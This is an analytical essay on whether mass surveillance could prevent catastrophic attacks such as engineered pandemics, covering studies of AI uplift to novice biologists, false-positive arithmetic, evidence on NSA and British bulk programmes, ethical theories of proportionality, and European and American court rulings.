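Cryptography can control who sees a piece of information, but people have to decide which information counts as dangerous. Explosives are easy for a sniffer dog to identify because they smell the same whatever their owner intends, but growing a virus for a vaccine can look much like growing it for an attack. *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (Leong, 2020) suggests monitoring that ignores every threat below a certain scale. But a message rarely shows how many people its writer wants to kill, and a system that waited until this was clear might act too late.

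Monitoring can be much narrower when the danger lies in the object itself. Abelson and colleagues mention photocopiers that block the copying of banknotes. Such a machine can do this without recording why someone wants the copy or reporting the attempt. Benchtop DNA synthesisers that block unauthorised jobs could work the same way, unless they also had to report repeated attempts.

A system can also protect nearly everyone's privacy and still serve a bad purpose. Trask and colleagues point out that any proposal for an ideal flow of information raises the question "ideal for whom?" A government could use the search that found the bank robber to identify people who had attended three opposition meetings. It would learn nothing about anyone else, but that would not protect the people it identified.

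Engineers can make it technically impossible for one official to change a list alone, for instance by dividing the key among several institutions. But the law determines which institutions hold the key and can require all of them to approve a change. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* predicts that fears of terrorism and war will lead to mass surveillance, which will then be put to other uses. The essay recommends catching and punishing officials who abuse the system, and changing laws that people routinely break, such as unrealistic speed limits, before cameras enforce them on everyone. Signal raised a similar concern in 2026 about a British plan for children's devices to block nude images, saying that such capabilities "never remain narrowly scoped", according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images*.

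People also have to believe the guarantee. An information science student replied to Leong's post that even strong protections would not win the public's trust, and that rumours of abuse would deepen the distrust. The chilling effect would therefore remain, even on behaviour the system ignored. She preferred targeted measures, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic biology equipment to keep records of their sales. Leong agreed that his system would be terrifying, but feared that having nothing like it would be worse once one person could kill millions.

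Publishing a design helps experts judge it, and WhatsApp released details of its scam detector early so that researchers could look for flaws. A system for catching people who make weapons would have to keep more secret, because a full list of what it looked for would help them avoid it. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that officials were following the approved rules without revealing the list, but few citizens could check such a proof themselves. Nielsen has a related worry, that technical solutions transfer power to the people who understand the technology. Most citizens would have to rely on experts, who don't always agree. *Bugs in our Pockets* disagrees with the experts at GCHQ about whether client-side scanning can be safe.

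## Whether monitoring could find the few who would cause a catastrophe

The argument for monitoring everyone depends on two factual claims: that some people will have both the ability and the wish to kill millions, and that monitoring would find them in time. If either claim is false, a monitoring system would be useless, even if it protected innocent people perfectly.

### Who could make a biological weapon

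Most of the recent evidence about ability concerns biology and AI. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that general-purpose AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Bengio and colleagues are much less certain how far this increases the danger, because an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Testing directly whether AI helps people make real weapons might break national laws or international treaties, so researchers often measure how much it helps with similar but harmless tasks.

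*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial, in a real laboratory, of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

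AI may still have helped. The people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would finish with AI and 12 per cent without it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

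Nine of the 153 novices, or one in seventeen, completed the core tasks without a teacher, so inexperience won't stop everyone. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and ready supplies, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified, so this doesn't mean that one novice in seventeen could make a virus alone.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Bad advice was therefore part of what held the novices back, and AI companies can correct it more easily than a novice's clumsiness at the bench. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Measuring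 how much novices improve with better advice would take another laboratory trial.

AI seems to help people more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also expect the benefit to vary by attacker. Someone working alone gets information and help with problems but must still do all the physical work, whereas members of a group can divide it according to their skills. A laboratory employee may already have what she needs. States gain less relative to their existing abilities, though even a small gain could matter a great deal in a well-equipped weapons programme.

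AI companies have mostly reported that they cannot rule out the danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for this reason, and Google DeepMind added safeguards after one of its models triggered an early warning. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without its safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These are the companies' own judgements about their products, and a danger they cannot rule out may still be small.

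Some outside scientists are less worried. The Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy thinks chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on the risk, according to a *New York Times* analysis summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr in September 2026. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider present precautions adequate. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons. Some suspicious requests seem to have come from state laboratories abroad, and a government monitoring only its own citizens would not find those requests.

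A lone novice with a chatbot therefore still seems unlikely to make a weapon that kills millions. A small team with a trained biologist is a more realistic danger. A team would also be easier to find through monitoring, because its members have to communicate with one another.

### Who would want to

Bostrom judges it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but nobody has counted. Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented group that had both the wish to kill on a huge scale and serious means. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. Its nerve gas killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least twelve on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

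Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They concluded that its biological programme had failed, but that its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. Few members worked on the weapons, and most knew nothing about them. Aum shows that a leader can recruit skilled people for mass murder, but it is one group in several decades, and its biological weapons failed even though it had money and scientists.

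Airline pilots offer a rough check on how many people would use great destructive power if they had it, since each pilot can kill a few hundred strangers on any working day. Pilots deliberately crashed perhaps five airliners between 1994 and 2024, though investigators have disputed some of these cases. If about 200,000 airline pilots were working at any time, that is one deliberate crash for every 1.2 million years of work, or one pilot in 40,000 over a thirty-year career.

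That rate is 25 times Bostrom's one in a million, even though airlines screen their pilots. But most of these pilots seem to have wanted to end their own lives without caring what happened to the passengers, and they needed only a few minutes. Someone making a pathogen would have to keep wanting to kill millions of people through months of difficult work.

A few people have wanted everyone dead. The philosopher Émile Torres collects examples in *Who would destroy the world?* (2018), including Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting. Harris wrote in his journal that nobody should survive. He and his accomplice spent about a year preparing, and most of the bombs they built failed to explode.

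Bostrom expects more people to attempt an attack once somebody has shown that it can be done. Columbine supports this, because many later school shooters studied it and some copied it. One in a million is therefore a reasonable guess for how many people might kill a city's worth of strangers if it were easy and others had done it. Probably fewer would work patiently towards the end of civilisation, and fewer still could also succeed.

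### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million adults are plotting mass murder. Suppose also that software monitoring everyone catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 99 plotters and flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter found.

Even if the software is 99.9 per cent accurate about innocent people, the chance that someone it flags is guilty is only about one in a thousand. Innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one, so a 0.1 per cent rate of *false positives* (innocent people or messages wrongly flagged as dangerous) produces about a thousand false alarms for every true one. Someone who hears only the accuracy figure may wrongly assume that anyone flagged is probably guilty.

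If police imprisoned everyone this software flagged, they would imprison 1,000 innocent people for every plotter, ten times as many as Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept. To meet his ratio of 100 to one, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

But a flag need not lead to prison. Bostrom mentions a milder policy that would only bar weak suspects from buying the equipment and materials they would need for an attack. Most of the 100,000 would never notice such a ban, though it could end the career of a biologist among them. A state could also have an officer examine each case before anything happened to the person. Suppose the officers recognise 95 per cent of the remaining plotters and clear 99 per cent of the innocent people, and detectives who then investigate in person do equally well:

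| Stage | Plotters still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software monitors everyone | 99 | 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Officers review each case | 94 | 1,000 | about 11 |
| Detectives investigate in person | 89 | 10 | about 0.1 |

Two rounds of review turn a list of almost entirely innocent people into one on which nearly everyone is guilty. The workload would also be manageable. If each case took two hours, about 120 officers could review all 100,000 in a year. False positives therefore don't necessarily make mass screening impossible, but officials would still have looked into the private lives of 100,000 innocent people.

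But each stage of review also clears some plotters. The software missed one, and the officers and detectives let another ten go. If any of those eleven could destroy civilisation, the system would have failed by the standard of Bostrom's argument. Officers could avoid this by clearing people only when they were nearly certain, but then many more innocent people would remain under suspicion.

The table also assumes that errors at each stage are independent. Software might flag a novelist who is researching a book about a plague, and an officer who reads the same messages might make the same mistake. The officer can judge better if she learns something the messages don't show, such as that the suspect has a publisher and no access to a laboratory.

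The result depends even more on whether the software classifies people or messages. In the example, it classifies each person once. If it instead classified every message, and each adult sent fifty a day, the same 0.1 per cent error rate would produce five million false alarms a day. To keep false alarms to 100,000 a year, it could wrongly flag no more than about one message in 18 million.

If the country had only one plotter, the software would still flag about 100,000 innocent people to find that person. The rarer the threat, the more innocent people the software flags for each plotter it finds, and most of the evidence suggests that people both willing and able to cause a catastrophe are much rarer than one in a million.

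### What surveillance has found

The best public evidence on real programmes comes from the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read classified files. In January 2014 it reported on the National Security Agency's collection of nearly all Americans' telephone records, which showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

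Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one that left the records with the telephone companies. According to the board's 2020 report, the new version cost about $100 million over four years and twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. One of those leads resulted in an investigation.

The board reached a very different conclusion in July 2014 about surveillance under Section 702, a law that lets the agency collect the messages of particular foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. In about thirty of the cases the board reviewed, this surveillance had revealed a terrorist or a plot that the authorities did not know about. One was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. Analysts were monitoring an email address that al-Qaeda used in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, wrote to it for advice about explosives.

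Under Section 702, the NSA needs no separate warrant for each target, and it collects many Americans' messages to foreigners. But it had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and a reason for choosing each one. It found Zazi because he contacted someone analysts were already monitoring. That success supports following the contacts of known terrorists much more than it supports searching a whole population's messages for people not yet under suspicion. The program would not have found a microbiologist who wrote to nobody.

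Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at the Washington think tank New America reached similar conclusions from public records in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014). They examined 225 people whom they linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology and whom the United States had charged with terrorism since 2001. Bulk telephone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the investigations, and surveillance under Section 702 in 4.4 per cent. Ordinary methods, such as informers and tips from families and communities, started most of them. For more than a quarter, however, the public record did not show what started the investigation, so secret surveillance may have contributed to more cases than they could identify.

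British evidence is more favourable to bulk surveillance. David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined about sixty secret case studies for his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). He found that bulk interception and the bulk collection of communications records had helped to stop terrorists and other serious threats, and that the alternatives were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. His team had security clearance and could question the agencies, but the agencies chose many of the cases, and outsiders cannot check them.

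The American findings may differ partly because the programmes did different things. Searching domestic telephone records is a narrow method, and we can infer little from its failure about the interception of foreign messages. The American board also asked whether one programme had made a difference that others could not have made. An agency can truthfully say that a source was useful even if the investigation would have succeeded without it.

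### Warnings that other people already had

Many attackers reveal their intentions beforehand. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone, and found that 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. Peterson and colleagues (2021) found that nearly half of 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States had revealed their plans to others. These studies cover people who attacked or whom the police caught, and the most careful plotters may tell nobody.

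This evidence can support arguments both for and against monitoring everyone's messages. If a plotter tells a friend by text message, a state that reads everyone's messages can learn about the plan even if the friend stays silent. But the friend knows the plotter and can judge whether he means it, without intruding on anyone else's privacy. Plotters who knew that the state read everything might also stop confiding by text, and friends might be less willing to help police they had come to fear.

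Two men murdered the British soldier Lee Rigby in 2013 even though, as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found, they had already appeared in seven investigations by the security services. Five months before the attack, one of them had written online to an extremist abroad about wanting to kill a soldier, but the agencies did not see the exchange until after the murder. The committee thought there was a significant possibility that they could have prevented the murder if they had seen it in time. Reading private messages can therefore help, but in this case the agencies already had the man's name and could have sought his messages without reading everyone's.

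Police also had warnings about Aum. In the summer of 1994 people living near its compound complained of strange smells, and later that year police found traces of nerve agent chemicals in the soil. A newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. In March the sect attacked the subway, partly to disrupt a large raid that police were still preparing. Acting sooner on the evidence they had would have helped more than further surveillance, but Aum's legal status as a religion had made the authorities cautious.

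### When reports outnumber investigators

A system that finds more suspects can leave the police less able to catch the dangerous ones. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford examined this problem in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), a study of how American technology companies report child abuse. The companies send their reports to a national clearing house, which forwards them to police around the world. The clearing house received about 36 million reports in 2023.

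The researchers interviewed police officers, company employees and staff at the clearing house. Officers often could not tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports might look the same, though one would lead to a child who was still being abused and the other to nothing. Companies often left out useful information, and some reports were about pictures that people had shared as a joke or in outrage. The researchers collected estimates that 5 to 8 per cent of reports in the United States led to an arrest.

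The main difficulty is that officers have too little time and information to find the most urgent cases among these reports. False positives are only part of the problem, since many of the reports do concern illegal material. The difficulty would be worse in a system for finding mass killers, because nearly all its reports would concern innocent people. Such a system might also have far more money, since a government that believed in the danger would not leave the reports to overworked local police. The government could hire more reviewers, but their judgements would still depend on what each report contained.

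### Whether this record applies to an unprecedented attack

Ordinary terrorism is imperfect evidence about attacks that could kill millions, because it makes monitoring look less effective in some ways and more effective in others. Most terrorists in these studies used guns, knives or simple bombs, and some prepared for only a few days. Making a pathogen would probably take much longer and require unusual purchases or laboratory work, so investigators would have more to notice. Telephone records don't show what someone is growing, so the failure of the American programme does not show that cameras over laboratory benches would fail.

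Monitoring can also be justified by fewer successes when each one prevents a catastrophe. A programme that prevented one shooting in twenty years might not justify reducing everyone's privacy, but one that prevented a pandemic in that time almost certainly would. If the catastrophe might happen only once in a century, neither a lack of successes nor a century without a catastrophe is strong evidence about whether the programme works.

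Surveillance has succeeded mainly by following connections to known groups, and a lone microbiologist may have none. Investigators know a good deal about how terrorists behave before an attack because there have been hundreds of attacks to study. Even so, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2008 that automatically identifying terrorists by searching data for patterns was not feasible, partly because there were so few cases to learn from. The problem is worse for attacks that would end civilisation, because none has ever happened.

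The 99 per cent is therefore the least certain number in the calculation. Officials could run the software on ordinary messages to measure how often it flags innocent people, but they could not measure how many real plotters it would miss. People hired to imitate plotters could read about mass murderers and might still not behave like them.

### What AI analysis changes

The National Research Council reached its conclusion before computers could interpret text well. An older program might flag a message for containing the word "anthrax", whereas a current model can use the whole conversation to recognise a student preparing for an examination or a farmer worried about his cattle. It can also write an explanation for the officer who reviews the case, which would partly answer Levy and Robinson's objection to unexplained tips.

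If this reduced false positives a hundredfold, to one innocent person in 100,000, the software in the example would flag about 1,000 innocent people, or ten for each plotter, instead of 100,000. The arithmetic doesn't rule out such a large improvement, but nobody has published evidence that any system performs this well on a whole population. Anthropic's statement that it blocked several suspicious attempts shows that a company can find some worrying users. Outsiders cannot work out its error rates without knowing how many innocent biologists it also blocked or how many dangerous users it missed.

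AI could also do the second review, which would make it almost free. This would be risky if both reviews used the same model, since a model that misjudged a message once would probably do so again. Two different models might also make the same mistakes if their developers had trained them on similar text. An officer who questions the suspect or inspects her laboratory can learn things that her messages don't contain.

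Plotters can also use AI to make a suspicious message look innocent, or run an open model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. Bengio and colleagues point out that people planning cyberattacks can already move their use of AI entirely offline. AI makes it easiest to find plotters who carelessly discuss their plans on a monitored service, but those with the patience and skill to make a pathogen are the most likely to avoid such services. To find them, a state would still have to monitor people's physical activities.

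## How much intrusion a catastrophic threat can justify

Suppose someone might release a pathogen that kills 100 million people, and monitoring everyone's messages would make this slightly less likely. People who accept both claims can still disagree about whether a state may monitor the messages. Some would compare the expected harms and choose the smaller one. Others think people have a right not to be monitored that gives way only when the danger is very great. Courts mostly ask whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, and they look closely at who controls it and for how long.

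### Weighing expected harms

Richard Posner, an American judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, thought governments neglect improbable disasters. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he proposed multiplying a disaster's probability by the harm it would do and comparing the result with the cost of preventing the disaster. He counted lost liberty among the costs, so in his view a greater danger justifies greater restrictions.

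Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year that the pathogen kills 100 million people. That is an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If monitoring reduced the chance by a tenth, it would save an average of 1,000 lives a year, though in almost every year it would save nobody.

Posner's method compares those lives with lost privacy in a common unit, usually money. American regulators generally value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, saving 1,000 lives a year is worth $10 billion a year, or about $33 per person in a country of 300 million. If monitoring cost nothing to run, it would be worthwhile if the average person would pay less than $33 a year to avoid being monitored. Bostrom's Panopticon, at a hypothetical $140 a head, would cost far too much for such a small reduction in risk.

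The answer changes completely with the probability:

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected lives saved each year | Value per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | about $3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about $33 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | about 33 cents |

Most people would probably accept a lot of monitoring in the first case and hardly any in the last, but nobody can tell which case is real. If the yearly chance of an attack is one in 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance of a century without one. If the yearly chance is one in a million, that rises to 99.99 per cent. A century without an attack is therefore almost no evidence of which figure is right, and even weaker evidence if the technology has changed during that time. The assumed reduction of a tenth is just as uncertain.

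Posner suggested making such guesses explicit through what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which works backwards from what a government spends on preventing a disaster to the probability that would justify the spending. If people would each pay $100 a year to keep their messages unmonitored, monitoring costs the country $30 billion a year. A government that introduces it is acting as if the yearly chance of an attack were at least three in 10,000. Critics can then ask officials to defend that number, although the officials may have no better evidence for it than the critics have against it.

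This uncertainty is a problem for supporters of monitoring, because they could justify almost any measure by imagining a larger disaster. Their opponents could do the same with the risk of tyranny, since an extra one in 100,000 chance each year of an equally terrible tyranny would cancel the whole benefit. But opponents can't rule out monitoring just because the danger is unproven, since a state that leaves messages alone is also relying on a guess that the chance of an attack is low.

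The calculation also leaves out some of the harm of a catastrophe and some of the value of privacy. If 100 million people died at once, hospitals, governments and food supplies might collapse, so the harm would be greater than if the same number of deaths were spread over many years. What people would pay for their own privacy also doesn't include what they gain from other people's. Someone who would happily let the state read her email may still benefit when a journalist can talk to a source in private.

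### Rights that give way at a threshold

Many philosophers think it is wrong to violate someone's rights just because doing so would produce a larger total benefit. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. By the same reasoning, a slightly larger total benefit would not justify violating a right not to be monitored.

Few of these philosophers believe that rights must be respected however large the disaster. Robert Nozick defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but he left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". On a threshold view, a right rules out an act until the harm at stake reaches a certain level. Above that level, whether the act is permissible depends on its consequences. The threshold would presumably be much lower for reading someone's email than for torturing them.

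Menges (2024), in *Climate change and state interference*, gives the example of someone who, through no fault of his own, is about to break your children's little fingers. If there is no other way to stop him, you may break his finger, or perhaps even his leg, but you may not slowly torture him to death. Menges is sure there is a threshold between these cases but admits that it is hard to say where. Critics of threshold views reply that any exact number would be arbitrary, since it would be strange if a state could read everyone's messages to save a million people but not to save 999,999. This objection is weak because many real differences have vague boundaries, but an official deciding whether to switch on a monitoring system still needs to know which side she is on.

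Improbable disasters are harder for threshold views to handle. If the threshold applies to the harm an attack would do, 100 million deaths must be above it, but then even a one-in-a-billion chance of the attack would be enough to suspend the right. If the threshold applies to the expected harm, the figure in the example is 1,000 deaths a year. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and few Americans would let the government read everyone's messages to save 1,000 of them. Someone who believes in rights with thresholds therefore needs to estimate the probability almost as much as Posner does. She could avoid this by refusing to count a danger until there is solid evidence for it, and European judges have done something similar.

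### Who loses liberty, and who gains security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people said that the balance between liberty and security had shifted. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised this idea in *Security and Liberty* (2003). He saw no reason why people's rights should shrink automatically whenever respecting them has worse consequences, since rights exist partly to stop the majority from restricting them for that reason. According to *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, he thought anyone who wants to restrict a right must consider what is special about that right and how one person's rights relate to another's.

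Waldron pointed out that the people who lose liberty are often not the people who become safer, though talk of a balance suggests that each person trades some of her own liberty for security. After 2001, most Americans gave up very little, while the government detained and questioned many Muslim immigrants. A search for biological weapons might burden foreign biology students most. Lever similarly thinks that racial profiling puts the burden of everyone's security on an already disadvantaged group.

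Waldron also worried that a state with more power to protect people from terrorists has more power to harm those people. Someone who is safer from terrorists but less safe from the police may not be safer overall.

Waldron's last concern was whether the gain in security is real. Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance* quotes Waldron's suggestion that much of the demand for restrictions is symbolic, because frightened citizens want to see their government do something "striking and unusual". If a government announced after an attack that it was reading everyone's email, it might reassure people even if the attacker had never used email. On Waldron's view, we cannot assume that people are gaining security just because they are losing liberty.

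In Macnish and Henschke's edited collection, Tom Sorell argues that tracing Covid infections had a stronger justification than bulk data collection against terrorists, because it rested on established sciences and arguably saved many more lives. He thinks its justification depended mainly on whether it was linked to accurate and timely testing for the virus. There is no comparable test for whether someone intends to make a pathogen.

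A careful follower of Posner could accept most of Waldron's argument by counting the losses of minorities separately, including the danger from officials and demanding evidence that a measure works. She could not accept his objection to trading rights at all. His point about distribution is weaker when the threat is a pandemic, because the minority whose messages the state reads would be among the people saved.

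Waldron (2009) later considered an argument that favours security more in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue's work on basic rights. If people who are dead or terrified cannot enjoy any of their rights, security may be a precondition for having rights at all. But a dissident who fears arrest also lacks security, so the argument also supports protecting people from the state. Brookings' *Against a crude balance* describes liberty and security as a "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other and can also threaten it.

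### What the state owes people who threaten nobody

In *Out of Proportion?* (2020), Kira Vrist Rønn and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen apply a distinction from the ethics of war to surveillance. *Narrow proportionality* limits what may be done to people who have made themselves liable to harm, for instance by planning an unjust attack. *Wide proportionality* limits the harm to everyone else. A man who is planning a bombing has little ground for complaint if police listen to his calls. But if they also record his sister because she phones him every Sunday, they need a justification that does not depend on anything she has done.

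The usual justification for intrusion is that it is the lesser evil. Menges quotes Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen's version, which holds that a smaller harm to people who aren't liable is preferable to a greater harm to other people who aren't liable. He thinks this is incomplete because an official might infringe someone's right to privacy without harming her, so he prefers to speak of a conflict between rights.

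In bulk surveillance, nearly everyone is in the sister's position, and most have even less connection to a plotter than she does, so a state can't appeal to the plotter's guilt to justify reading their messages. The agency also reads innocent people's messages deliberately, to find out which people it can ignore, whereas it records the sister only incidentally. In war, most ethicists think it is much harder to justify killing civilians as a means to victory than killing them as a side effect of bombing a weapons factory. Reading an email is far less serious than killing someone, but the same distinction suggests that bulk surveillance needs a stronger justification than the incidental recording of a suspect's relatives.

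### The climate parallel

Menges thinks states may sometimes risk the privacy of people who aren't liable, and uses climate change as his example. He considers two measures. In one, the state would record every car's movements to decide where to put charging stations and to discourage speeding. In the other, it would watch wildfire-prone areas, perhaps with drones, since people caused 84 per cent of American wildfires between 1992 and 2012. He assumes that both measures would work and that no morally better alternative would work as well.

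He then argues that climate change threatens the same things that privacy is usually said to protect. Privacy helps people form close relationships, but floods and droughts force friends and families apart, and refugees in crowded camps have little privacy. Privacy protects people from discrimination, but climate change does the most harm to countries that did little to cause it. Privacy also protects people from states that are too powerful, while climate disasters may leave people in states too weak to feed or shelter them. Menges thinks that independent judges and a free press can make a powerful state fairly safe, but that a state that can't meet its people's basic needs is always dangerous to them.

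A pandemic that killed 100 million people would threaten all these things too, so his argument gives some support to monitoring people to prevent one. But the two cases differ. Nearly everyone contributes to climate change, so information about nearly everyone is useful. Menges contrasts this with terrorism, where such data may not help to predict attacks and the state could watch particular suspects instead. Climate change is also already killing people (he cites an estimate of more than 60,000 deaths from heat in Europe in 2022), whereas an engineered pandemic is only a possibility. Finally, rich states cause much of the harm from climate change themselves, while a state that fails to catch a microbiologist has failed to protect people. Most people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one.

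An anonymous referee objected that Menges's reasoning might lead, one measure at a time, to an authoritarian state. Menges replied that a state's right to track cars does not by itself give it the right to track air travel or credit cards. The state has to weigh the benefits and harms again for each addition, including what it could infer from all the data together. He concedes that this procedure might justify some drastic measures, and he is inclined to accept them. He also thinks the state should compensate people it harms by infringing their privacy.

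Menges discusses proportionality in detail but not necessity, although he guesses that some interference in people's lives is now necessary to stop climate change. Necessity may matter more with pathogens. Suppose that screening DNA orders and improving indoor air reduced the yearly chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Monitoring that removed a tenth of the remaining danger would then save 100 expected lives a year instead of 1,000.

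The necessity test is harder to apply when the less intrusive measure is slightly less effective. Suppose the state had to choose one measure, and screening would remove 8 per cent of the danger while monitoring would remove 10 per cent. Screening does not strictly achieve the same end, so monitoring would pass the test. But the state would still have to decide whether the extra 2 per cent, or 200 expected lives a year in the original example, justifies reading everyone's messages instead of only checking DNA orders.

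### How courts decide

Judges look at how concrete the threat is, how many people a measure affects and who can stop it. They rarely try to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has been strict about *data retention*, which means requiring companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made companies keep everyone's records for between six months and two years. In 2016 it ruled that member states could not impose general retention even to fight serious crime, though they could require retention for particular people or places.

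In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed an exception for serious threats to national security that are "genuine and present or foreseeable". A state facing such a threat may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order, and the state may renew it if the threat continues. The court later ruled that ordinary crime does not qualify, however serious. A group known to be trying to make a pathogen might well meet this condition, but the general possibility that someone will one day invent an easily made weapon probably would not.

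These rulings concern records, and the court treats the contents of messages differently. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. EU law requires any restriction of a right to respect its essence, so this holding is the closest the court comes to a limit that no benefit can outweigh.

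The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention, has been more willing to accept bulk surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), which arose from Snowden's disclosures, it held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the Convention. It found that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to searching them, then to reading them and keeping or sharing the results, so each stage needs safeguards. It ruled that Britain had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister had approved the warrants instead of someone independent of the government, and partly because the applications had not described the kinds of search terms analysts would use. By the time of the judgment, Britain had changed its law so that a judicial commissioner must also approve bulk warrants.

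In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the same court considered a law that required messaging services to store everyone's communications and help the security services decrypt them. The authorities had demanded information that would let them read the messages of six Telegram users suspected of terrorism. The court accepted that Telegram could not weaken encryption for those six without weakening it for everybody, and it found the decryption requirement disproportionate. This reasoning matters for any plan to search encrypted messages for dangerous activity, though the court did not rule on scanning messages on people's own phones.

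The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in a series of robberies and obtained 127 days of location records from his phone companies without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for such records, even though a company holds them. The majority said that its decision did not cover collection for foreign affairs or national security, and that emergencies such as bomb threats, active shootings and child abductions could justify obtaining records without a warrant. Police who had just learned that a microbiologist was about to release a virus could probably trace her phone without a warrant, but the emergency would not allow them to trace everyone's phone on the chance of finding someone like her.

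### Section 702 and the EU proposal in late 2026

Legislators are fighting over two of the largest existing programmes. In the United States, Section 702 authorised the foreign surveillance that helped to stop the planned New York subway bombing. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress approved a short extension in April but could not agree on a longer one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), orders that a special court had already approved remain in force until they expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last date for collection under them. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

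The main dispute is about Americans who communicate with foreign targets. The agencies store those messages, and officials can search them for a particular American's name without a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains that a federal district judge ruled in December 2024 that such searches need a warrant unless a recognised exception applies, but the special court has rejected that argument. A warrant rule could include exceptions for emergencies, as an earlier proposal in Congress did for imminent threats to life. That exception would cover a known plot to release a pathogen.

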